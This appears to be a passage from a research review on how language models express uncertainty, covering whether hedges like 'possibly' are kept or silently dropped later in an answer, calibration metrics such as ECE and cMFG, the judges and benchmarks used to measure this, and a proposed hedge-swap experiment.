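Small changes are harder to detect when a program scores one sentence at a time. Belem and colleagues made minimal edits to scientific sentences to make them sound more or less certain. Classifiers trained on human ratings detected the decreases but mostly missed the increases, because many of the originals already scored near the top. One classifier gave a sentence with "suggested" a 0.997 probability of being certain, and 0.999 when "strongly support" replaced "suggested".

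Language models had a similar problem. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, often gave the original and the edited sentence the same score when it rated each separately from 0 to 1. When it saw both together, it correctly identified the more certain one in 69 of 100 pairs where the edit raised certainty and 52 of 100 where the edit lowered it. The larger GPT-5.4-mini, instructed to reason first, got 91 and 99 right. Separate scores would probably reveal a change as large as "possibly" to "since", but a direct comparison seems much safer for a change from "suggests" to "shows".

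Belem and colleagues built their main measure around such comparisons. They define the change in certainty between an original text and its rewrite as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

where c is expressed certainty. Their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, estimates the difference without giving either text a score of its own. It receives the texts as A and B, with nothing to show which is the original, and chooses one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The researchers convert these to a scale from −2 to 2, on which a positive number means that the rewrite sounds more certain. The numbers only rank the changes, so a 2 isn't necessarily twice as large as a 1.

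Models can favour a text because of its position, so the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts match, that verdict stands. If both favour the same text but one is stronger, the weaker verdict counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie when the researchers calculate how often certainty rose or fell. Between 7% and 18% of pairs of scientific sentences gave conflicting verdicts, depending on the task and on which model wrote the rewrite. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, reviewed the conflicting cases, but about a third remained unresolved because its verdict also changed with the order.

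To check the judge against people, Belem and colleagues had 129 annotators compare 240 pairs on the same five-point scale, after excluding nine others who failed quality checks. The annotators agreed only weakly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' consensus, while the average annotator's had a correlation of 0.34 with the consensus of the others.

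So the judge predicts what a group of readers will think better than a typical single reader does, which is good enough for comparing average rates over hundreds of pairs. But with a correlation of 0.47, its score for any one pair could be far off, and because people agree so little, many pairs may have no clear right answer. The annotators also saw only scientific findings and rewrites of them, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the judge scores advice on a server.

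### Following a claim through an answer

Finding a dropped hedge within one answer requires more than comparing two given sentences. The following procedure combines methods that researchers have mostly used for other purposes.

1. Split the answer into claims, and keep each hedge with its claim.
2. Link repeated statements of the same claim, along with any conclusion or advice that depends on it.
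3. Score the certainty of each statement.
4. Look for evidence between the first statement and the later one, and estimate how much it supports the claim.
5. Label the hedge as kept, dropped or justifiably strengthened.

The server answer contains four claims: that a leak caused the crash, that the server went down at 4:10, that it came back at 4:25, and that customers lost no data. The last sentence repeats the claim about the leak and adds a recommendation that depends on it. If "possibly" scores 0.42 and the plain restatement scores 1, certainty rises by 0.58. Nothing between the two statements supports the rise, so the answer has dropped the hedge.

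This result doesn't depend much on which survey we use. The rise is 0.63 if "possibly" scores 0.37, as in Mosteller and Youtz's review, and 0.49 if it scores 0.51, as in the models' ratings. The rise is still 0.11 for a reader who takes "possible" to mean 89%, the highest figure that Ulmer and colleagues cite, but a program that ignored changes smaller than 0.2 would not count that as a dropped hedge.

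Now suppose that the answer reports the memory log before the last sentence. If we start from 0.42 and keep the earlier figures for the log, 0.9 if the leak was the cause and 0.3 if it wasn't, seeing memory run out raises the leak's probability to

(0.42 × 0.9) ÷ (0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.3) = 0.68

The log would justify changing "possibly" to "likely", but "since" would still overstate the probability by 0.32. A snapshot showing 11 gigabytes that the library never released would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of seeing that when a leak hadn't caused the crash were only 0.01, the probability that a leak caused it would rise to 0.98, and stating the cause without a hedge would be reasonable. The table gives the results for these and two other versions of the answer.

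| Later text | Evidence in between | Certainty, first and later | Highest justified | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If the leak caused the crash, upgrade the library." | None | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.42 | Kept |
| "Since the leak caused the crash, upgrade the library." | None | 0.42, 1 | 0.42 | Dropped |
| "Since the leak caused the crash, upgrade the library." | Log shows memory running out | 0.42, 1 | 0.68 | Dropped |
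| "Since the leak caused the crash, upgrade the library." | Snapshot shows 11 gigabytes never released | 0.42, 1 | 0.98 | Justifiably strengthened |
| "Upgrade the library and close the ticket." | None | 0.42, close to 1 | 0.42 | Dropped |

"Close the ticket" contains no claim about the leak, so the score in the last row estimates how probable the leak would need to be for the advice to make sense. A program that looked only for repeated claims would miss this case.

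### How far each step has been tested

Splitting text into claims is the best-tested step. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models did this with low error rates compared with human annotators. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), methods for detecting false statements generally worked better on claims than on whole sentences. Smaller units help with sentences like the last one in the server answer, which contains both a reason and a recommendation. But fact-checking doesn't require keeping the hedges. If a tool built for that purpose turns "a leak possibly caused the crash" into "a leak caused the crash", it removes the hedge before it can be measured.

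There is less evidence on how to link statements of the same claim. FACTWASH matches a stored memory to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it, and requires an overlap of at least 25%. "Since the leak caused the crash" would match the first sentence of the answer, which contains all its content words, but "The bug took the machine down" would not, because it makes nearly the same claim without sharing any content words with that sentence. When FACTWASH finds no match, it reports the memory as uncheckable instead of passing it, which would be a sensible rule for answers too.

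FACTWASH also looks for hedges in the sentences next to the matched one, because people write things like "Alice has admin. Not sure though." Within a single answer, this could make the program miss a dropped hedge. If "since the leak caused the crash" came directly after "a leak possibly caused the crash", the program would count the plain statement as hedged. But searching only the matched sentence would wrongly count a dropped hedge in passages like Gretel's warning about the wolf, where an earlier "might" also covers the next sentence.

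Other methods link claims across different texts. Bouchard and colleagues compare each claim in an answer with the most similar claim in other answers to the same question. Belem and colleagues use a model to align claims in a document with those in its rewrite, then compare their certainty. They tried the radiology version of this method on 160 pairs with known changes in certainty, and it generally identified the direction of the change correctly. But they also used those pairs to improve the judge's instructions, so they don't count this as formal validation. They didn't run a similar check on the version for academic abstracts.

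Humans have validated the scoring step only on pairs of an original sentence and its rewrite. Belem and colleagues note that other uses of their judge would need separate validation. Two statements within one answer can be harder to compare because they often serve different purposes. In the server answer, one is a diagnosis and the other justifies a piece of advice.

No published test seems to measure how well a judge checks for evidence between a hedged claim and a later unhedged version of it. Researchers could build one in the same way as Belem and colleagues' edited sentences. They would write answers containing both versions of a claim, with a relevant finding, an irrelevant fact or nothing between them. They would know the correct label for each answer and could see whether a judge chose it. These artificial answers would probably be easier to judge than real ones, where the evidence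 may be several paragraphs away or only partly relevant.

### Long answers and the missing benchmark

No public benchmark appears to test whether ordinary answers keep their hedges. Existing tests of uncertainty in long answers usually score each claim once, as UNCLE does. UNCLE has about 4,000 questions that each ask for a paragraph on a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease, and each question lists the facts to include. A question about *The Godfather* asks for facts such as its director, producer, cast and release date. UNCLE also has more than 20,000 short questions about the same facts.

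To find out what a model knows, Yang and colleagues ask it each short question five times and count the fact as unknown if every answer is wrong. They then ask for the paragraph, with an instruction to express uncertainty where needed. GPT-4o labels each fact in the result as correct, incorrect or uncertain. One of their measures is the share of unknown facts that the model marks as uncertain:

unknown-to-uncertain rate = unknown facts marked uncertain ÷ all unknown facts

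The highest hedging rate among ten models was 6% for long answers, from GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 1%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. They still show a problem with counting dropped hedges, because a model that hardly ever hedges has few hedges to drop, and its low count would not be evidence of caution.

UNCLE's fixed list of facts makes models easy to compare, because every model is judged on the same details. But each fact gets a single label, which can't record a change in certainty within the answer. If a paragraph says that a film "may have come out in 1971" and later relies on that date to call the film the director's first, GPT-4o has to give the date either the "uncertain" label or one for a firm statement. Yang and colleagues compare the certainty expressed about the same fact in a short answer and a long one, but these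 are separate answers, so the comparison can't show whether a hedge is dropped within one text. Their figure caption and discussion also define the mismatched cases in opposite ways, so it isn't clear which format was uncertain more often.

Averaging over claims has a similar weakness. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) averages Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score over all the assertions in a response. The hedged and plain statements about the leak scored 0.57 and 0.85 earlier, which average 0.71. An answer that gave the leak a probability of 0.56 both times would also average 0.71, without dropping a hedge.

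A benchmark for hedge retention would need tasks in which a model returns to an uncertain claim. For example, one could give a model incomplete server logs and ask for a diagnosis, a repair and a one-line summary for a manager. Several people would label each case, since one person's labels can be unreliable. When Kwon labelled 40 stored memories a second time without seeing the first labels, the two sets matched for only 28.

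### From single cases to a rate

Counting dropped hedges per answer mostly favors models that hedge little or write briefly. Suppose two models each hedge 100 claims. The first returns to 40 of them and drops 10 hedges, and the second returns to 10 and drops 4. The first model's readers encounter more dropped hedges, but the second model drops the hedge on a larger share of the claims it returns to (40% against 25%). Both figures are worth reporting, along with the number of hedged claims each model never mentions again, because a model that returns only to its best-supported claims can appear to be growing more certain in general.

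The count also depends on how large a change must be to be counted. In Belem and colleagues' test of rewriting findings as news, between 44% and 75% of rewrites changed in certainty, depending on the model. Counting only changes that the judge called clear lowered the range to between 4% and 16%. Rises in certainty still outnumbered falls for four of the five models, so the threshold affected the direction less than the total. Even a slight change may matter in medical advice, while for a film summary it may be reasonable to count only clear changes.

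### Sources of error

Shortening a text can by itself remove hedges, because there is less room for them. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, but that news rewriting still had an effect after they allowed for length. For several models, about half of the news rewrites within one word of the original's length sounded more certain. In an ordinary answer, the final recommendation is often the shortest part, so a study should compare it with other sentences of similar length before concluding that models drop hedges especially often in recommendations.

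A judge's false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. Belem and colleagues tested an early version of their judge on 100 pairs written to be equally certain. It marked a rise in certainty in 9 and a fall in 4, and gave inconsistent verdicts on 25. If 50 of 1,000 linked pairs of statements contained a real rise, and the judge found 91% of these, as it did with the edited sentences, it would report about 46. If it also reported a rise in 9% of the other 950, it would add about 86 false alarms, and only about a third of the reported cases would be real. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, since some of the "equal" pairs may have differed slightly. Three of the researchers labelled a sample and had trouble agreeing.

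A judge's detection rate may also depend on the question it is given. Kwon asked two Claude models whether a stored memory would mislead a later reader. Of 20 real memories that a person had marked as misleading, Haiku 4.5 caught 30% and Sonnet 5 caught 50%, while FACTWASH's word-based checks caught 95%. The models often explained their misses by correctly noting that the memory preserved the core fact, but the memory was misleading because it dropped the uncertainty. The comparison probably overstates FACTWASH's advantage, because Kwon appears to have tuned its matching threshold on the same collection of memories. On deliberately unusual phrasings, Haiku 4.5 caught 92% and FACTWASH 58%. A judge of dropped hedges should therefore answer a narrow question about certainty rather than a general one about accuracy or harm.

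A judge may also rate its own writing too favourably. GPT-5.4-mini rated its own rewrites as less distorted than those of some other models. But Belem and colleagues saw the same pattern when they scored the rewrites with a classifier trained on older data, so self-preference is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Another mistake is to count repeats of one claim as independent evidence. If an answer calls the leak a possible cause once and then states it as fact five times, it has dropped one hedge and repeated the error four times. The same goes for running one question many times. In Kwon's experiments on memory, 60 claims, each tested six times, gave 360 comparisons per model. If results for the same claim had a correlation of 0.5, those 360 comparisons would carry about as much information as

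360 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 103

independent ones. Kwon therefore treats the claim as the unit of analysis. The choice of claims matters as well. An earlier set of ten, all about office work, suggested that the effect under study was small and perhaps absent, while 60 claims from seven kinds of writing showed a clear one on the same models.

Ordinary software faults can distort the count as much as any of these, and one in Kwon's experiments is especially relevant to hedges. The experiments compared two ways of marking a claim as uncertain, in a labelled field or in brackets after the claim. A model compressed the notes, and a second model call judged whether the uncertainty had survived. The judge had to reply in JSON, a strict data format, and quote the hedge it had found. When the compressed notes contained two hedges, the judge put two separate quotations where the format allows one. The program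 couldn't read the reply, recorded no verdict, and counted the hedge as lost.

The fault affected about 6% of trials, the ones in which the uncertainty had survived most clearly. It was more common for notes with brackets, which made the labelled field look better than it was. The field's advantage was 9.3 percentage points with the fault and 4.0 when Kwon reran the same design without it. The same error could affect the server answer if it began "A leak may possibly have caused the crash", because the extra hedge would make the statement more cautious but also make the program more likely to record no hedge.

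Kwon now saves every raw reply and reports how many the standard parser can't read. In the later data, 33 of 4,104 replies needed a more forgiving parser, which recovered a verdict from all 33. Kwon also labelled 50 memories by hand and agreed with the judge on 43. Kwon reread the other seven and found that most were probably human errors, because the memories were dense lists in which a four-word entry was easy to miss.

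## Does "likely" stand for the same confidence each time a model uses it?

A model can stay consistent with an earlier "likely" only if the word means roughly the same thing each time the model uses it. Suppose a model writes "likely" both when it is 90% sure of a claim about a server and when it is 60% sure of a claim about a drug. An answer that repeated "likely" throughout would then look consistent even if the model's confidence had changed a lot. The calculations so far have used a single value for each hedge, mostly taken from surveys of people, and models may use the words differently.

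### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy over many claims. We sort the claims into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group between its average confidence and its share of true claims, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy − confidence|

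Suppose the engineer keeps a record of 100 diagnoses from one model. The model stated 60 of them outright, and 48 of those were right. It called the other 40 "likely", and 20 of those were right. If a plain statement counts as 1 and "likely" as 0.7, then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.8 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

The wording is off by 20 percentage points on average. But a low ECE doesn't show that the words are informative. The model was right 68 times in 100, so if it had attached "68% sure" to every diagnosis, its ECE would have been 0, but the engineer couldn't have told the better diagnoses from the worse ones from the wording.

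### Faithfulness within bands of confidence

ECE compares a model's wording with its accuracy. The faithfulness score, 1 minus the gap between expressed certainty and intrinsic confidence, leaves accuracy out.

Averaging this score over many questions can give a misleading comparison of models, because a more confident model can score higher without expressing its uncertainty any better. A model that never hedges always has an expressed certainty of 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. Suppose two such models each answer 100 questions. The first has a confidence of 0.95 in 90 answers and 0.55 in the other 10, so its faithfulness averages 0.91. The second has a confidence of 0.95 in 10 answers and 0.55 in the other 90, so its faithfulness averages 0.59.

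Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and weight the bands equally. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. In the example, the bands containing 0.95 and 0.55 count equally, so both models score 0.75. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 if its answers cover all ten bands. Gani and colleagues, who apply the measure to reasoning traces, average only over the range of confidence that a model shows.

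With an ordinary prompt, the five models that Yona and colleagues tested never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the models were prompted to hedge where needed, Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70. These models are old, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) still reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models.

That paper also treats 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. This is right for a model that always sounds certain, but other uninformative wording scores higher. A model that described every claim as equally likely to be true or false would be 0.25 away from its confidence on average, so it would score 0.75. One that picked its level of certainty uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A cMFG of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence, and it helps to check the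 correlation between the two. Yona and colleagues found this correlation weak even for two of their best combinations of model and prompt.

### How often a model is right after each word

Both measures above rely on the meanings people give to hedges. But a model could use "likely" in its own sense and still be informative, as long as it used that sense consistently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using a measure called marker confidence. A marker is any phrase that shows how sure the model is, and its marker confidence is the share of answers containing it that are right. In the engineer's record, "likely" has a marker confidence of 0.5, and plain statements have 0.8.

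These values come from the record, so they fit it perfectly and need to be tested on new questions. If the model's next 40 "likely" diagnoses concern network faults and 32 are right, the share right is 0.8, and the old value for "likely" is off by 0.3.

Liu and colleagues had seven models answer questions from seven datasets, including general knowledge, school mathematics, medicine and law, using one marker in each answer. They calculated each marker's value on part of a dataset, then applied it to new questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 8 percentage points on questions from the same dataset and 18 on questions from a different one. When the models gave percentages instead of words, the average ECE was 17. The comparison favours the words because the researchers fitted the markers' values to each model's record but used the percentages unadjusted.

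Markers also tended to be less accurate on datasets where the model was less accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two accuracies. A calibrated model would use "likely" less often on a harder dataset, but its "likely" answers would be right just as often as on an easier one. Across datasets, the standard deviation of a marker's accuracy was about 23% of its average, or 16 percentage points for a marker with an average accuracy of 70%.

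Models mostly didn't keep their markers in the same order of confidence from one dataset to another. A consistent order would put "very likely" above "likely" in every dataset, even if the confidence each stood for changed. The rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere and 0 no relation. The highest for any model was 0.37. More accurate models generally had steadier markers, so current models may do better than these, which date from 2024 or earlier.

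Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. This seems unfair, because three of the datasets had yes-or-no questions, and a model with only 10% confidence in one answer to such a question should give the other.

Duan and colleagues fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best explained which of a model's answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the value for "almost certain" was 0.677, compared with 0.92 for people, and the value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853. "I think" got 0.710, higher than either phrase. "Likely" got exactly 0, which read literally would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word. The fitting used only 300 questions per dataset, so some phrases probably had few examples, and the researchers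 may have rescaled the values, since they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. No single value is strong evidence, but the order of the phrases clearly differs from the human order.

Duan and colleagues judge such values by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. With the human values, GPT-4o's AUROC on school mathematics problems was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound slightly more certain than its right ones. Values fitted to GPT-4o raised this to around 0.6.

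### How sure a model is when it uses each word

Accuracy after "likely" could fall on unfamiliar questions even if the model always used the word at the same level of confidence. The model might simply be wrong about how much it knows. To separate the two, Liu and Cohan leave accuracy out and calculate a *marker internal confidence*:

marker internal confidence = total intrinsic confidence of the sentences with the marker ÷ number of those sentences

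If a model writes "likely" in three sentences and its repeated answers give them confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the marker internal confidence of "likely" is the average, 0.7, whether or not the sentences are true.

Liu and Cohan ran 13 models on 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedging marker per sentence when uncertain. They then used the average confidence for each marker to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing it. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 within a task, depending on the model, and between 0.12 and 0.29 across tasks. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The confidence behind a word therefore also changes with the subject, so poor self-knowledge can't fully explain the earlier results.

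Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but it isn't clear that its hedging words are more informative. Within a dataset, the values of its different markers had a standard deviation of only 8% of their average. When nearly every phrase goes with nearly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but the reader learns little from the choice of phrase.

Liu and Cohan's results suggest that most models are better at separating hedged sentences from unhedged ones than at separating one hedge from another. The order of markers had a rank correlation of at least 0.68 between datasets for 11 of their 13 models. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but much of the agreement between datasets came from counting the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Most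 models showed a clear fall, but the correlation stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which is hard to explain.

The hedges may still have some structure. In the larger models, the markers' confidence values clustered around several levels. Such a model might have a few levels of certainty, each shared by several phrases. It could then use "likely" and "probably" interchangeably, but use "possibly" for a different level.

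### Choosing a word for a given probability

A model could know exactly how confident it is and still choose its words badly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested word choice alone by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, presented as the output of a forecasting program, about events such as floods, cancer or a good restaurant meal. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

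The models generally picked the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices across different inputs were less orderly. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues counted violations of a model's own ordering, such as using "likely" for a lower probability and "unlikely" for a higher one. They call models with such violations "miscalibrated", so the result isn't directly comparable with an ECE. The models did worse on the certainty of the forecast than on the likelihood of the event, and changing only the setting could change their choices. When the researchers gave the models the most probable value and a measure of precision, the setting mattered less but the miscalibration remained.

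Part of the weakness on certainty may come from the test. The score penalises a model for leaving any of the seven phrases unused. But even the vaguest set of estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a model might reasonably never use "completely uncertain". Six of the nine models were also small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, although GPT-5.4 was among the other three.

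Given this result, a researcher who ran the server question ten times and saw "likely" every time couldn't conclude that the model uses the word consistently. The runs would show only that the same question gets the same word. They wouldn't show what confidence the word stands for, or whether it stands for the same confidence on other questions.

### What a hedge tells the reader, and what its absence tells

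All the marker studies above prompted models to use markers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied hedges that models produce unprompted. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked only for accurate and concise answers.

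Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The overall figure is somewhat too high for our purposes, because the raters counted only phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges and put "likely" in the same middle category as plain statements. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, but agreed fully after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers.

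Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge carried some information. But the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The AUROC was only 0.56 because if we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, usually neither has a hedge and the pair is a tie.

The figures imply that about 44% of attempted answers were wrong. A reader should therefore raise their estimate that an answer is wrong to 64% on seeing a hedge, but lower it only to 40% on seeing none. When questions had missing details, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. For the rest, they guessed what the question referred to and got 52.0% of the answers wrong. Yet they hedged only 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, and the difference could be due to chance.

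Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, found a much clearer relation between hedges and accuracy, using a system that helped the model choose its hedges. The model first wrote short notes on what it knew about a question. A small trained network estimated each note's reliability and labelled it "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". The model then wrote an answer from the notes and some retrieved facts, following an instruction to match the notes' confidence. The table gives the accuracy of the part of the answer based on the model's own knowledge.

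| Wording in the answer | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls in the expected order for both models. This shows that a model can pass on hedges that something else has calibrated, which is easier than choosing them itself. The gap between the two lower levels is uncertain for Qwen because it comes from 219 answers, many of them to different versions of the same questions.

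The figures for "likely" here, 41.7% and 51.2%, are below the roughly 70% that people take the word to mean. The labelling rule probably explains much of the gap. It rewards a true and useful note twice as much as it penalises a false one, so useful notes get stronger wording than their reliability alone would justify. Under its formula, a useful note gets "I believe" if its chance of being true is between about 33% and 67%. Designers can therefore change what "likely" means by changing a reward, without users having any way to know.

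The last row is more worrying because Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers and Llama in 29%, despite the instruction to match the notes. Some of those answers may have had no relevant note to draw on. In both models, answers without a hedge or booster were about as accurate as the average answer (roughly 62% for Qwen and 60% for Llama), so readers could infer almost nothing about accuracy from the lack of one. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements about as much as on boosted ones. Qwen's boosted answers were right 21 percentage points more often than its plain ones.

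The two studies are compatible. Hedges can separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones, at least roughly and within one kind of task. But if the model leaves most answers unhedged, the hedges distinguish few of them, and the AUROC can be low even when the hedges are well chosen. Neither study tests whether answers with the same hedge would be equally accurate on another subject, and the marker studies suggest that they often wouldn't be.

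### What unstable words do to a test of consistency

If a model calls a claim "likely" and later states it outright with no new evidence, a fixed table that scores "likely" as 0.7 and a plain statement as 1 records a rise of 0.3 on any subject. But if the model's "likely" means a confidence of 0.9 on servers and 0.55 on drugs, the plain statement overstates its confidence by 0.1 on servers and 0.45 on drugs. Readers see the same change in wording both times. A study of how answers mislead readers can therefore use the values people assign to hedging words, while a study of whether models misreport their own confidence needs values estimated for each model and task.

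Changes from one hedge to another are harder to interpret. If GPT-4o first called a claim "almost certain" and later wrote "I think", its confidence would fall clearly on the human scale, from 0.92 to 0.63, but rise slightly on the values that Duan and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o. Since models don't reliably keep their hedges in order of confidence, it seems safer to group phrases into a few broad levels and count only moves between levels. A model used as a judge may add its own error. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models interpreted probability words differently depending on whether they already treated the statement as true. Such a judge might score "the leak likely caused the crash" higher if it already treated a leak as plausible.

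Comparing earlier and later statements within a single answer avoids some of these problems, because both concern the same claim and subject. Differences between tasks matter again when a study pools answers on many subjects. One model might then seem to drop serious hedges more often than another only because it was asked more questions of the kind where its "likely" stands for less confidence.

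Chance alone can make a model look as if it tends to drop hedges. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the models hedged about 17% of the answers they attempted. If a model hedged each mention of a claim at random with a probability of 0.17, a researcher who collected its hedged claims and checked the next mention of each would find no hedge in 83% of them. But the model would have no tendency to grow more certain, because about 14% of all claims mentioned twice (0.17 × 0.83) would go from hedged to plain, and another 14% would go from plain to hedged.

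The hedged-to-plain cases could still mislead readers and would still count as dropped hedges. But researchers who track only claims that start with a hedge can't distinguish this random model from one whose claims steadily become more certain as it writes. To do so, they would also have to track claims that start without a hedge and count how many gain one.

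## Does writing a hedge change what the model writes next?

Testing whether a hedge affects what the model writes next requires changing the hedge by hand and checking whether the later text changes. Even a perfect count of dropped hedges wouldn't show this, because a model that is uncertain about a leak might write the same cautious ending without the first "possibly".

### The hedge-swap experiment

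A researcher could take the first sentence of the server answer and write four versions of it:

- "A memory leak in the image library caused the crash."
- "A memory leak in the image library possibly caused the crash."
- "A memory leak in the image library likely caused the crash."
- "A memory leak in the image library certainly caused the crash."

The model then continues each version many times, as though it had written the sentence itself. A judge records whether each continuation treats the leak as the cause, treats it as one possibility, or does not mention it again. In ordinary answers, whether the model writes "possibly" may depend on how sure it is. Here the researcher chooses the word, so any consistent difference between the continuations must come from the wording.

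The comparison needs to include the continuations that never return to the leak. Suppose that, of 100 continuations after the plain sentence, 80 return to the leak and 60 treat it as the settled cause. Of 100 continuations after the sentence with "possibly", 40 return to it and 30 treat it as settled. The share of all continuations that treat the leak as settled falls from 60% to 30%. Among only those that return to the leak, the share is 75% in both cases, so a comparison limited to them would miss the difference.

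A difference between the endings still wouldn't show that the model had kept track of the claim, because "possibly" might just make the whole answer more cautious. To check this, the researcher could move the hedge to another claim ("The server possibly came back at 4:25") and see whether the model becomes equally careful about the leak. The hedge could also work indirectly, by leading the model to list other causes, which make the ending more careful. Supplying the two middle sentences along with the first would rule this out. The judge should see every continuation after the same plain first sentence, so that it can't tell which version the model received.

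The experiment would take fairly little compute. With 200 questions, four versions of each and 20 continuations per version, the model would write 16,000 short texts. If the effect of a marker varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the researcher could estimate its average effect to within about 4 points.

A bigger obstacle is that most closed models don't let users supply the beginning of the model's own reply, as Tsui (2025) notes in *Self-Correction Bench*. Pasting the sentence into the user's message isn't a good substitute, because Tsui found that models often correct an error there that they leave uncorrected in their own reply. Models that reason before they answer pose another problem, because their reasoning may already describe the leak as certain. An answer that begins with "possibly" would then contradict the reasoning, and the experiment would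 measure how the model handles the contradiction.

No published study appears to have tested whether writing a hedge changes what a model writes next. The closest studies changed something other than a hedge, or measured something other than how the model later used the claim.

### Swapping other words

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) already used the sampling method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then went through the answer token by token. At each position, they substituted other tokens that the model had given a reasonable probability, sampled a batch of new continuations from each, and used a second model to extract the final answers. They were looking for "forking tokens", tokens whose replacement leads to a very different outcome.

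The researchers found many forking tokens, where the choice of a single token changes the likely final answer. In one answer, the correct actress, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, after which nearly all the probability moved to the wrong one, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were content words, such as the year in a question about the current British head of state. Others were punctuation marks, spaces, or a choice between "that" and "who".

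If "who" can redirect an answer, "possibly" presumably can too. But the same result suggests that almost any swap might change the ending, so a changed ending after a hedge swap is weak evidence about hedges. A hedge-swap study would therefore also need neutral swaps, such as "the crash" and "the overnight crash", and the hedges would have to shift the endings further than these do, or more consistently in one direction. Bigelow and colleagues also considered only words that the model was fairly likely to write. That restriction seems sensible for hedges, because forcing "certainly" into an answer where the model would almost never use it may produce odd continuations.

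Researchers could adapt materials from two other studies. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took model-written answers and produced three versions of each, one with a phrase such as "very confidently", one with a phrase such as "I'm not sure" and one with neither. People then edited the wording to read naturally. These steps closely match the first half of a hedge-swap experiment, but other models then graded the answers instead of continuing them. *RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning to see how models respond. Its instructions for writing that reasoning require a confident tone with no hedging, so it holds constant what a hedge-swap study would vary.

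### Markers placed before an answer

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) provides the oldest direct evidence that markers affect later text. The researchers added 50 markers to trivia questions, so the model had to complete text like "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". The markers included hedges, boosters, source markers such as "Wikipedia says it's", and phrases that assume what follows is true, such as "We realize it's".

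Accuracy on the same questions could change by as much as 80 percentage points depending on the marker. On national capitals, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other markers. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after hedges, which weaken a claim, and 40% after boosters, which strengthen it. Verbs like "realize" accounted for most of the gap. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which was right 82% of the time after hedges and 79% after boosters.

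Patterns in training text might explain why a model would answer better after expressing doubt. Zhou and colleagues looked at the kind of text that models learn from and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tend to go with answers and expressions of certainty with questions. A model that had learned this pattern might be more likely to produce an answer after "I think it's" because answers often follow those words. If so, the hedge affects the text without adding any information about the evidence.

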